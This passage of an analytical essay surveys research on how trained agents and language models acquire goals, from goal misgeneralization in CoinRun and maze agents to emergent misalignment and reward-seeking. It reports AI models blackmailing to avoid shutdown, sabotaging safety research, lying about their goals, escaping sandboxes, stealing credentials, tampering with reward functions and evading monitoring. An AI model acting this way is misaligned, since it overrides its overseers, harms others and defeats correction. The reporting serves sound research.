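Pope and Turner's theory fits the salt-seeking rats poorly. Reinforcement had taught the rats to avoid the lever, and their sudden attraction to it came from a need for salt. If that attraction doesn't count as a value in Pope and Turner's sense, their theory leaves out some of the things that animals work hardest for.

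### Why a red object is worth half a coin

Even the simplest learner can value things it has never met, provided it describes them by features that they share with other things. Suppose an agent estimates an object's value from two features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

V = w₁ × red + w₂ × coin

Both weights start at zero. The agent meets only red coins, and each brings a reward of 1. After each coin, it changes both weights in proportion to the error:

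new weight = weight + α × (1 − V) × feature

With α at 0.1, the first coin raises both weights to 0.1, so the agent values the next red coin at 0.2. The second coin raises them to 0.18, and the third to 0.244. Because the two features always appear together, their weights change by the same amount and settle at 0.5 each, where the error is zero.

The agent now values a red coin at 1, which is correct. It also values a red object that is not a coin at 0.5, although it has never met one or been rewarded for one. The strict reading therefore fails for this agent and for any other that extends what it learned about one thing to another. An agent that kept a separate table entry for every object would still value the red object at zero, but it would be useless in any world where it kept meeting new things.

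The rewards alone did not determine the value of 0.5, because any two weights that add up to 1 predict them perfectly. If the weight on red had started at 0.6 and the weight on coin at zero, the same training would have ended with 0.8 and 0.2. If both weights had started at zero but the agent's sensors registered red as 2 instead of 1, a red object would have ended up worth 0.8 and a coin that is not red 0.2. What an agent comes to value beyond its training therefore depends partly on its initial state and on how it perceives things.

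Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) found something similar in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, excluding mazes in which it had to pass through the line to reach it. The agent had never seen a gem before, but it evidently responded more to colour than to shape.

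### The agent that ran past the coin

The same researchers are better known for an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralization, to distinguish it from the ordinary failure in which an agent does nothing sensible in a new situation.

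The agent may not have been completely indifferent to the coin, since it missed coins somewhat less often than an agent that could not see them would have. But *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent collected 59.13 per cent of the coins, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent, and suggests that the difference may come only from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic, the agent's value function, using 950 images from the game. It assigned a much higher value to the end of a level than to anywhere else, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. The policy had learned a goal other than the coin or the end of the level. When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So even an agent's own value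 function does not reliably predict what the agent will pursue.

In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where keys were always useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys could no longer help it get a reward.

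Calling these "goals" implies more than bad behaviour. Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, the agent must earn low reward in the new setting and follow a path that is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for a policy without one. In a small grid world, the estimated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck. The definition is incomplete because it does not specify what counts as low reward, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out.

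The evaluator here is the reward function, which gives no reward for reaching a bare wall. These agents therefore look like a counterexample to the evaluator reading. A defender of that reading could reply that the agents were only mistaken about where the coin was.

A later study by the same group, of a network trained to solve mazes, makes that reply less convincing. The network had learned to find cheese that was always within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the network had to choose at some point between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. The researchers could predict its choice 82.4 per cent of the time from three distances in the maze. The closer the cheese was in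 a straight line, the more likely the network was to go there, even after they allowed for the length of the path to it.

About halfway through the network, the experimenters found that 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with a recording from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network often sent it towards a spot they had chosen.

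The network therefore probably registered the cheese even in mazes where it headed for the corner. This comes close to refuting the evaluator reading for such agents. However, nobody has shown that the network predicted the corner would be empty, and it may have predicted nothing about the corner. The results also fit shard theory, since the network seems to have had two goals that were activated by different surroundings. Turner was one of the researchers, and he and Pope would presumably have expected this.

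### How the training situations decide the goal

Varying the reward's location during training reduces the problem. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later pursued them wherever they were placed. The maze agent needed more variation, and continued to use location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

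*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare exceptions may not be enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 in any maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99 per cent of training mazes and elsewhere in the rest. An agent that always goes to the corner will average at most 0.01 less than the best possible policy. Training never finds a perfect policy, and if it stops within that margin, it may produce this one. If most mazes after training have the cheese elsewhere, the same policy will do very badly.

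One proposal is to train on regret instead, the difference between the agent's reward in a maze and the reward the best policy would have received there. A second program searches for mazes where the regret is largest. An agent that ignores the cheese will soon face mazes with the cheese far from the corner, until ignoring it is no longer a good strategy. The proposal comes with a proof that a policy whose worst regret is within a small margin of the best achievable will also be within that margin of the best average reward in any mixture of mazes from the same space. In the accompanying experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced the wrong goal.

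The proof assumes that the designers' reward function gives the right answer in the unusual mazes too. It also does not cover situations that the second program cannot construct.

### Agents that do pursue reward

Turner's argument depends on reward being absent when the agent acts, but in some systems it is present. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and a separate reward model picks the one it scores highest. One reply in the 2024 discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* reasonably describes this as optimizing for reward.

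AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's programs for Go and other board games, fit that category less clearly. The same answer includes them because they search through possible moves before choosing one. AlphaGo judged positions partly by playing simulated games to the end, where the rules determine who has won. AlphaZero dropped those simulated games and relied on a learned value function, except where its search reached the end of a game. *Reward Function Design* says that far-sighted planning generally uses the learned value function instead of the true reward. A planner of this kind pursues whatever its value function rates highly, and the critic in CoinRun shows that those ratings can be very wrong.

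Turner accepts that an agent which searches directly for reward would optimize it. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could build. He also suspected that his conclusions would apply to many planning agents, depending on how much of their computation went into search.

According to another answer in the 2024 discussion, the argument fails even for model-free policy gradients. Suppose REINFORCE trains a simple network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. The network learns to choose left. If the experimenter then stops training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left forever. Turner thinks of a trained agent in the same way.

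Now suppose the network has a memory, receives its past rewards as input, and was trained while the rewarded lever changed from time to time. After a change, this network picks the wrong lever perhaps five times and then switches, even with its weights frozen. REINFORCE, which does no planning, has produced a network that tracks where reward comes from and adjusts its choices to get more of it.

This is a good counterexample to any claim that policy gradients cannot produce reward-seeking, but it does not show how common the result is. The network received reward as an input and needed that input to do well, which is not true of the CoinRun agent. The example also does not quite meet Turner's definition, because the network had no task apart from getting reward, so we cannot see which of the two it would pursue.

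The person who began the discussion cites the writer Gwern Branwen's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Seth Herd goes further, arguing that Turner's essay has little bearing on the agents that matter. People plan when a decision is important, so they fall outside the essay's stated scope, and Herd expects the same of any highly capable AI. He thinks a good enough planner will choose what it predicts to be most rewarding. For capable agents, this is close to the evaluator reading, because a planner could pursue a new source of reward that it had inferred but never experienced.

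Herd concedes that people sacrifice their lives for others and mostly say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated perfect happiness. He explains this by saying that people optimize for reward but do it badly, and that more rational people do it better. Almost any behaviour would fit this explanation without an independent measure of how badly someone is optimizing. The same evidence fits Turner's view at least as well, since people seem to protect the things that rewarded them in the past.

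The most sensible position seems to be Olli Järviniemi's, in a review published with Turner's essay. He agrees that it isn't true by definition that trained agents will care about reward, and praises Turner for pointing this out. He also thinks various kinds of reward-seeking are very likely, and that the essay is compatible with this.

### Turner on reward hacking

By 2025, language models had begun to cheat on their tasks in ways that earned high reward, and people were asking Turner whether this refuted his view. In an essay that December, he distinguished two behaviours that are both called reward hacking. The first is meeting the specification in an unintended way, as when a model writes the expected answers into its program so that the program passes a test without working. The second is optimizing reward itself, as when a model alters the code that calculates its reward in order to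 raise the number. Turner thinks researchers have seen a lot of the first and hardly any of the second. His main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials.

The distinction is useful, but it does more to defend Turner's claim than to support it. An agent that cared only about reward would also write the expected answers into its program if that was the easiest way to score well. He admits that different motives can produce the same behaviour, and that there is no experimental data on kinds of reward optimization that leave the reward mechanism alone. We therefore can't infer from a low rate of tampering why the models cheat.

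He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, and no longer endorses his argument that agents would form other goals before they had any concept of reward. Models may also have been trained on text saying that clever AIs always pursue reward, and may pursue it as a result.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one. He would consider himself wrong if a published result showed a system that chose reward over completing its task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied tasks, and that tried to influence the reward signal. His definition of a reward optimizer does not mention trying to influence the reward signal, so a system could meet the definition without proving his prediction wrong.

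### Reward as evidence

Turner and his critics disagree about whether agents pursue the reward signal or things that accompanied it. Paul de Font-Reaulx's May 2026 talk, *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes that in people and animals the signal is evidence about something else. An earlier online post, *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, made much the same proposal. In the discussion of that post, someone imagines a sadist who feels good whenever he hurts people but doesn't want to hurt them and avoids it. His reward system gives him evidence that hurting people is worth doing, but he doesn't believe that it is.

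De Font-Reaulx begins with a puzzle about whatever plays the role of reward in humans. It has to be simple and innate to drive learning, but it is also supposed to be what we ultimately want, and people want things like scientific truth and their children's happiness. If reward is only the innate signal, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggers it. But if reward means achieving our goals, we need another explanation of how we acquired those goals.

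He assigns the two roles to different things. He compares reward to vision, where the brain uses light on the retina to estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the object, not the light. In the same way, a reward signal provides information about a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and the mind tries to obtain that value rather than the reward signal.

In the formal version, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u of moving from situation s to situation s′ by action a. The agent never observes θ. After each step it receives an observation o, such as a pleasant taste, and updates its belief b in each possible θ by Bayes' rule:

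new b(θ) is proportional to P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × b(θ)

P is how probable the observation would be if θ were true. The agent's estimate of a situation's value is then the average of what each θ implies, weighted by belief:

V(s) = the sum of b(θ) × V(s if θ is true)

De Font-Reaulx's example is a person who wants a donut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and then wants it less. Suppose the person starts out thinking donuts are equally likely to be good for them (worth +1) or bad for them (worth −1), and that a pleasant taste has a probability of 0.9 if donuts are good and 0.6 if they are bad. One pleasant bite raises the probability that donuts are good from 0.5 to 0.6, so their estimated value is 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. Suppose the person also expects such a label on 20 per cent of foods that are good for them and 60 per cent of foods that are bad. Reading it lowers the probability to one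 third and the estimated value to about −0.33, so the donut becomes unattractive without a second bite or any new reward.

The formula also handles deception. If the person learns, before seeing the label, that a drug made everything taste pleasant, the taste was equally probable either way, so the belief returns to 0.5 and the value to zero. De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent of this kind would likewise not seize control of its own reward signal, because doing so would only produce misleading evidence.

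An agent can also skip Bayes' rule and use the observation in place of reward in ordinary TD learning. In a simple enough world, the estimates still converge on basic value as long as the signal is right on average. They fail to converge on it if basic value is healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar. That agent would behave exactly like a TD learner whose reward is sugar, so the proposal makes a practical difference only when the agent can reason about where its signals come from.

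This view is closest to the evaluator reading, but it uses basic value as the standard instead of the reward signal. It runs the same risk of circularity. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and says it need not correspond to anything in the world.

He offers the proposal mainly as an account of natural agents. It cannot apply to the CoinRun agent, which never observed its rewards and so could not treat them as evidence. The network that learned to switch levers did observe its rewards, and a language model that has read about its own training might in principle reason about what a reward was meant to indicate.

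## Aims that language models acquire without being rewarded for them

Developers first train a language model to predict a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on example conversations in which an assistant answers well (supervised fine-tuning). They usually introduce reward only after that, through reinforcement learning. An aim in the finished model could come from any of these stages.

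The rule for learning to predict text closely resembles the policy-gradient rule:

new w = w + α × ∇ log p(next word | text so far)

The pretraining update is REINFORCE with the reward R fixed at 1, except that each word comes from the text's author instead of the model. The model tries nothing out, and no signal scores the consequences of its words. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same rule to a narrower set of texts. Both stages therefore train the model without rewarding it.

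Even if accurate prediction counts as a kind of reward, the training rewards the model equally for predicting a murderer's next line and a nurse's, and never for killing or healing anyone. To predict both, the model has to represent what such characters are like. Researchers call these representations personas. Later training makes the helpful assistant the usual persona, but the others don't necessarily disappear.

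A persona may amount to a goal or only to a style of answering. A model with a goal should pursue the same end by different means in different situations, and keep trying when something gets in the way. Malicious answers to a list of questions don't show whether a model would do either.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

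In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set. They tested the copies on 44 prompts. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbery and fraud when a user needed money quickly. Copies trained on correct advice did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. A version of GPT-4o without safety training reacted to the fine-tuning in much the same way, so safety training made little difference.

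Wrong answers written by another model might carry a lot of information about a malicious character, so Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning. A grader gave o3-mini, a reasoning model, only a score, with higher scores for inaccurate answers. Misalignment spread again, and more strongly in a version without safety training. A score can't describe a character, so the model probably had one already. The written reasoning of these models sometimes included references to taking on a "bad boy" persona or something similar. References to personas other than ChatGPT were much more common in their reasoning than in that of models rewarded for accurate advice.

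Wang and colleagues looked for the persona inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They trained it on activity that pretraining text produced. From its 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most in the misaligned models, then narrowed these to the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. One of the ten responded to toxic characters. Adding it to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models' activity suppressed their misalignment.

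Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in previously aligned models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the persona came from pretraining, but a story that activates a feature did not necessarily create it. A stronger test would train a model without such stories and check whether bad advice still had the same effect.

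Other evidence suggests that emergent misalignment depends partly on what the model was like before the narrow training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity from before that training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also found that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions.

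Owain Evans, whose group discovered the effect, offers an explanation in an interview with Qureshi (2026). An assistant that is malicious when writing Python but kind otherwise would be a strange character, and pretraining text contains few like it. Suppose the model assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to a generally malicious assistant and 1 in 1,000,000 to one that is malicious only in Python. If both would write the same insecure code, the generally malicious assistant remains a thousand times more probable after the model sees that code. Evans considers this explanation incomplete because neural networks can also learn specific behaviours without generalizing them.

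His group also produced misalignment from training data that contained no bad behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, none of which identified him on its own. The model then gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although the experimenters had kept politics out of the data. It must have learned the connection between Hitler's musical tastes and his politics in pretraining. A similar method worked with American presidents, including the earliest ones.

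These changes can be easy to hide. Wang and colleagues restored an insecure-code model's alignment with about 200 good examples. But Evans reports that after such repairs, models often behave well in ordinary tests but become misaligned again in contexts that resemble the bad training. In one experiment, his group trained a model on a mix of normal recipes and seafood recipes with harmful ingredients. The model gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo when the question was about the maritime industry.

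Most of this evidence comes from single answers to questions, so it is better evidence of a change in character than of a new goal. The model that recommended robbery did not try to rob anyone or to persuade a reluctant user. A character can have goals, and the Hitler model described some, but describing a goal is much easier than pursuing it. The sensitivity to seafood is also evidence against a single aim that the model pursues everywhere.

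### Documents and stories about how AIs behave

Fine-tuning on bad advice shows a model examples of bad behaviour. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues from January 2025, tested whether descriptions of an AI's behaviour are enough to change how a model behaves. The researchers generated one set of documents in which Claude, Anthropic's model, often cheats to get reward, and another in which it never does. Neither set contained examples of cheating. Both used the relevant vocabulary about equally often, since otherwise frequent mentions of reward alone might have caused any difference in the results.

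They trained several pretrained models on one set or the other and then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. In Claude Haiku, a small model, reward hacking rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after training on the first set and fell to 2.9 per cent after training on the second. In the largest of the other models, it rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent with the first set and fell to 3.5 per cent with the second. But one model did not cheat more after the first set, and another did not cheat less after the second.

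The models' written reasoning changed more than their behaviour. In the largest model, the share of responses that reasoned about how to get reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 per cent after training on the documents about cheating. It also rose, to 2.2 per cent, after training on the documents meant to teach honest behaviour, perhaps because some of them explained that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximize reward.

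Realistic further training removed most of the worst effects and weakened the others. But an additional experiment suggests that the documents could still matter after their effects seemed to have gone. Hu and colleagues trained models whose reward-seeking had become very low after fine-tuning in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All the models began to cheat more, but those that had earlier trained on the documents about cheating showed much more reward-seeking. This result fits fairly well with Turner's later concession about pretraining, that reinforcement may strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

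Anthropic has since used documents to improve its models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) began with a failure called agentic misalignment. In fictional tests, a model working for a company learns that someone plans to shut it down and finds information it could use for blackmail. Claude 4 models sometimes used it. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether reward training had accidentally encouraged the blackmail, but concluded that safety training had mostly failed to cover such situations, so the model fell back on the behavior it had learned to predict, during pretraining, from an AI in a dramatic story.

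One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Another is that training on new stories changed the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model on fictional accounts of AIs behaving well, none specifically about blackmail, and then on ordinary conversations. Its misalignment rate was significantly lower than that of a control model trained without the stories. In a larger experiment, a mixture of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

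They also compared ways of training on example responses. The rates below are averages over three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None of these examples | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations, with responses that also reason about ethics | About 3% |
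| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice data is the most informative because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. It had 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 85 million in the larger set. The rate was 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution. So the quality of the reasoning mattered much more than whether the example ended in the right action.

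These improvements also persisted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution, and gave all four the same kind of reward training for harmlessness. The versions that were better at the start were still better at the end.

### When documents decide what the same examples teach

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a pretrained Llama model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie and expressed similar tastes. One copy's documents explained these tastes by a concern for affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American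 political positions. Copies trained on the documents but not on the conversations generalized less well, so both kinds of training contributed.

The cheese conversations were as ambiguous as the red coins were for the simple agent. What that agent came to value depended on its initial weights, and what the Llama models came to value depended on the documents they were trained on earlier. Neither copy received any reward.

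The method also reduced a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. Training on both documents and example conversations lowered one Qwen model's misalignment rate in tests from 68 to 5 per cent and another's from 54 to 7 per cent. Either kind of training alone achieved much less. However, ordinary fine-tuning of the second model matched this result when it used enough examples that included written reasoning.

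None of these results clearly shows that a model acquired a goal. The two Llama models carried a preference from cheese into art or politics, which is more than a habit of praising cream cheese, but they only chose or endorsed things and faced no obstacles. The agentic tests do involve action, since a model has to read emails, notice an opportunity and decide what to do. However, the instructions had given the model a strong goal that a shutdown would frustrate, so blackmail that looks like flexible pursuit of survival may have been pursuit of the assigned goal by whatever means the scenario offered. A lower rate of blackmail shows that the model refrains from it more often, which it could do without having acquired a new aim.

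Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Some of Kutasov and colleagues' findings are consistent with this. Training on situations like the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits, while training on advice and stories did better. A model's answers also differed depending on whether it was asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, which suggests that the model had not fully adopted the character it had learned about.

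### Reward for cheating that spreads to other conduct

In the cases so far, the aim came from the unrewarded part of training. Rewarding one kind of behaviour might also produce aims that the reward never favoured. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on a model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks in a realistic training setting. As Evans recounts in the interview with Qureshi, the model tried to sabotage safety research when they let it help with that work in a real codebase. When asked about its goals, it sometimes reasoned privately that it really wanted as much reward as possible, and then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless.

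Sabotaging research does not obviously help a model pass coding tests, so it may be an aim that nobody rewarded. It could also be a means to a rewarded aim, since a model that seeks reward would have a reason to sabotage research that it expects to stop it from cheating.

A larger experiment favours the second kind of explanation, at least for a different model. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments where they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole login details and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward function, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader and tried to evade monitoring. Its written reasoning showed a strong desire to score well. Before this training, the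 model never carried out unauthorized attacks.

When there was no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, the model appeared well aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or get reward beyond the current task. They conclude that it wanted reward on that task. The 2025 model behaved differently, so cheating does not always generalize in the same way, but the two models differed in too many ways to tell why.

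This is the best evidence of a goal in any of these experiments. The model used many different means, several of them in long sequences, to reach the same kind of end, and it got around obstacles. But reward had favoured that end throughout training, and only the range of things the model would do to reach it grew. Comparing the model with its starting point also can't separate the effect of cheating from that of extensive reinforcement learning. That would require a model trained for as long on tasks without loopholes.

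Turner predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce a reward optimizer unless someone set out to make one. He could argue that Qi and colleagues did set out to make one, since they chose environments they knew were vulnerable to cheating. But they consider their training a plausible imitation of what would happen if a developer made no great effort to prevent cheating, which weakens that argument.

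Evans's persona account may also fit such models less well. He thinks most sophisticated behaviour in current models works through a persona, but that reward hacking may reflect a drive for reward that is not fully part of the assistant's character. The forum post *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* goes further, arguing that reasoning models' ability comes from something other than simulating a character, so we should not expect the theory to apply to them unchanged. The "bad boy" reasoning in o3-mini suggests that personas still matter after some reward training, but it doesn't show how much they matter after a lot of it.

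### The same model before and after reward training

Comparing a model at different points in its reinforcement learning can show what reward adds. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares checkpoints, or saved copies, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that had not included safety training. The study examines how much the model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader would reward.

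They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained them on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, called a list comprehension, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions if the grader wants them) − (rate if the other authority wants them)

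Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. It would be negative if the model had followed the developer instead, and zero if it had followed neither.

The gap tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the gaps stayed fairly small. This comparison is a useful control because late checkpoints might learn more from documents in general, which should have affected every authority. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended far more on its belief about the grader. In one test, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not finish its task without that tool.

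Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose inclinations they knew. They trained models to flatter the user, the developer or the grader, and each model showed the largest gap for the authority it had been trained to flatter. The gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, rose from 33 points to 86 after another group trained it to cheat for reward, though a second model that had learned cheating less thoroughly changed much less.

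The results suggest that reward training strengthened the model's tendency to seek the grader's approval, rather than its obedience in general. They don't show whether the model sought that approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both. We also don't know what caused the early, smaller gap. Hu and colleagues' experiment makes it plausible that what a model has read about graders affects how much it comes to seek their approval.

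### Do a model's preferences hang together?

A language model's answers might randomly echo different texts, whereas an agent with values should have preferences that are consistent with one another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) tested 23 language models for this consistency. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They also swapped the order of the options, because models may favour whichever comes first.

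They then fitted a utility, or worth, to each outcome. Because a model does not always give the same answer, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

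Larger models had more coherent preferences. One test looked for circles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that values have emerged in these models in a meaningful sense. Some of the values they found were disturbing. In some cases, for example, a model valued itself above human beings.

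Coherent answers are good evidence that a model isn't echoing at random, but weaker evidence that it has goals. A novelist could answer all these questions consistently on behalf of a character without wanting what the character wants, and a model that has learned a persona could do the same. The model answers with a single letter, and nothing happens to it or anyone else as a result. Averaging over the two orders can also mislead, because a model that always picks the first option will look indifferent between the outcomes when it may have no view about them. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) builds on this work but acknowledges that whether language models have values is still disputed.

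Evidence from behavior outside questionnaires would be more convincing. Evans describes a small example in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Something like loyalty to Anthropic seems to have affected an answer that should have been neutral, though that loyalty could have come from pretraining text, from examples or from reward.

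At present, coherent preferences among outcomes do not seem to imply that a model pursues a single dangerous aim everywhere. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 found no dangerous coherent misaligned goals, but it did find some limited misalignment that depended on context. Such findings call for caution, because Qi and colleagues' model passed many ordinary alignment tests and misbehaved mainly when there was a grader to satisfy.

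### Which readings survive for language models

The strict reading fails here too. It implies that the two Llama models, which had never received any reward, should have valued nothing, yet each had acquired its own preferences about things its examples did not cover. This experiment would not count against the strict reading if those preferences were only styles of answering, but Qi and colleagues' model also valued stolen answer keys in situations it had not met in training, and that is more than a style of answering.

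The generalization reading is false as worded if we count the Llama models' preferences as values, because their learning did not start from rewarded states. Replacing "reward" with "training" avoids this problem but leaves the claim with little content, since a network's behavior can depend only on its initial weights, its training and its current input. The useful part of the claim is about how learning spreads. The experiments with cheese and bad advice indicate that it spreads along connections the model has already learned from text, which may be quite different from the ones the designers had in mind.

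This exception also differs from that of the salt-seeking rats, whose innate evaluator supplied the new value. The language models had no such evaluator for affordable art, and learned their preference for it without being rewarded.

The evaluator reading has little basis in models that have only learned to predict text. Prediction training scores how probable a word is, not how good an outcome is, so there is no evaluator to approve of cheap transport or American culture. The models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for inaccurate advice are a less clear exception than they first appear, because their grader might well have given high scores to terrible advice about money too, if it had been used to score it.

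The evaluator reading explains models' behaviour much better after heavy reward training. Qi and colleagues' model pursued whatever its grader would score highly, using methods that had never been rewarded, and mostly behaved well when no grader was present. The later o3 checkpoints also adjusted their behaviour to what they believed a grader wanted. The 2025 model's sabotage is the most likely exception, but it would not be one if the model expected the sabotage to protect its future reward, and we don't know whether it did.

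## How far the findings about animals carry over to artificial agents

The salt-seeking rats suggest an argument about machines. Rats came to want something that had never rewarded them, so machines trained with reward might do the same. With its premises written out, the argument runs:

1. Rats rushed to a lever although everything that had followed it had disgusted them.
2. They did so because they had learned what the lever led to, and an innate evaluator rescored that outcome when their bodies ran short of sodium.
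3. Machines trained with reward also predict outcomes, and also have an evaluator that rescores them when circumstances change.
4. Such machines may therefore suddenly want something that has never rewarded them.

The evidence supports the claims about rats fairly well, apart from the doubts about earlier learning and the lack of a replication. The claim about machines is true of only some designs.

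The conclusion could also be true for a different reason. The maze agent that ran to a yellow gem had never received reward for reaching a gem, and generalization explains its choice without any evaluator. So we don't need the rat findings to show that machines can pursue unrewarded things. The rat findings would add the more specific possibility that a strong learned preference could reverse at once, without further training, because something inside the agent had changed.

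### What becomes of the reward signal

A rat's evaluator stays active throughout its life. When the rats in the lever experiment lost sodium, their hormones changed how rewarding they found salt, whether or not they were learning. A typical trained network has no counterpart to this, because it no longer receives reward once it is in use. Changing the CoinRun agent's reward function after training would therefore have no effect on the agent.

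*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) states that artificial agents typically rely on objectives that somebody else specifies and do not regulate themselves. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) notes that models that handle both text and images generally do not monitor their own internal state.

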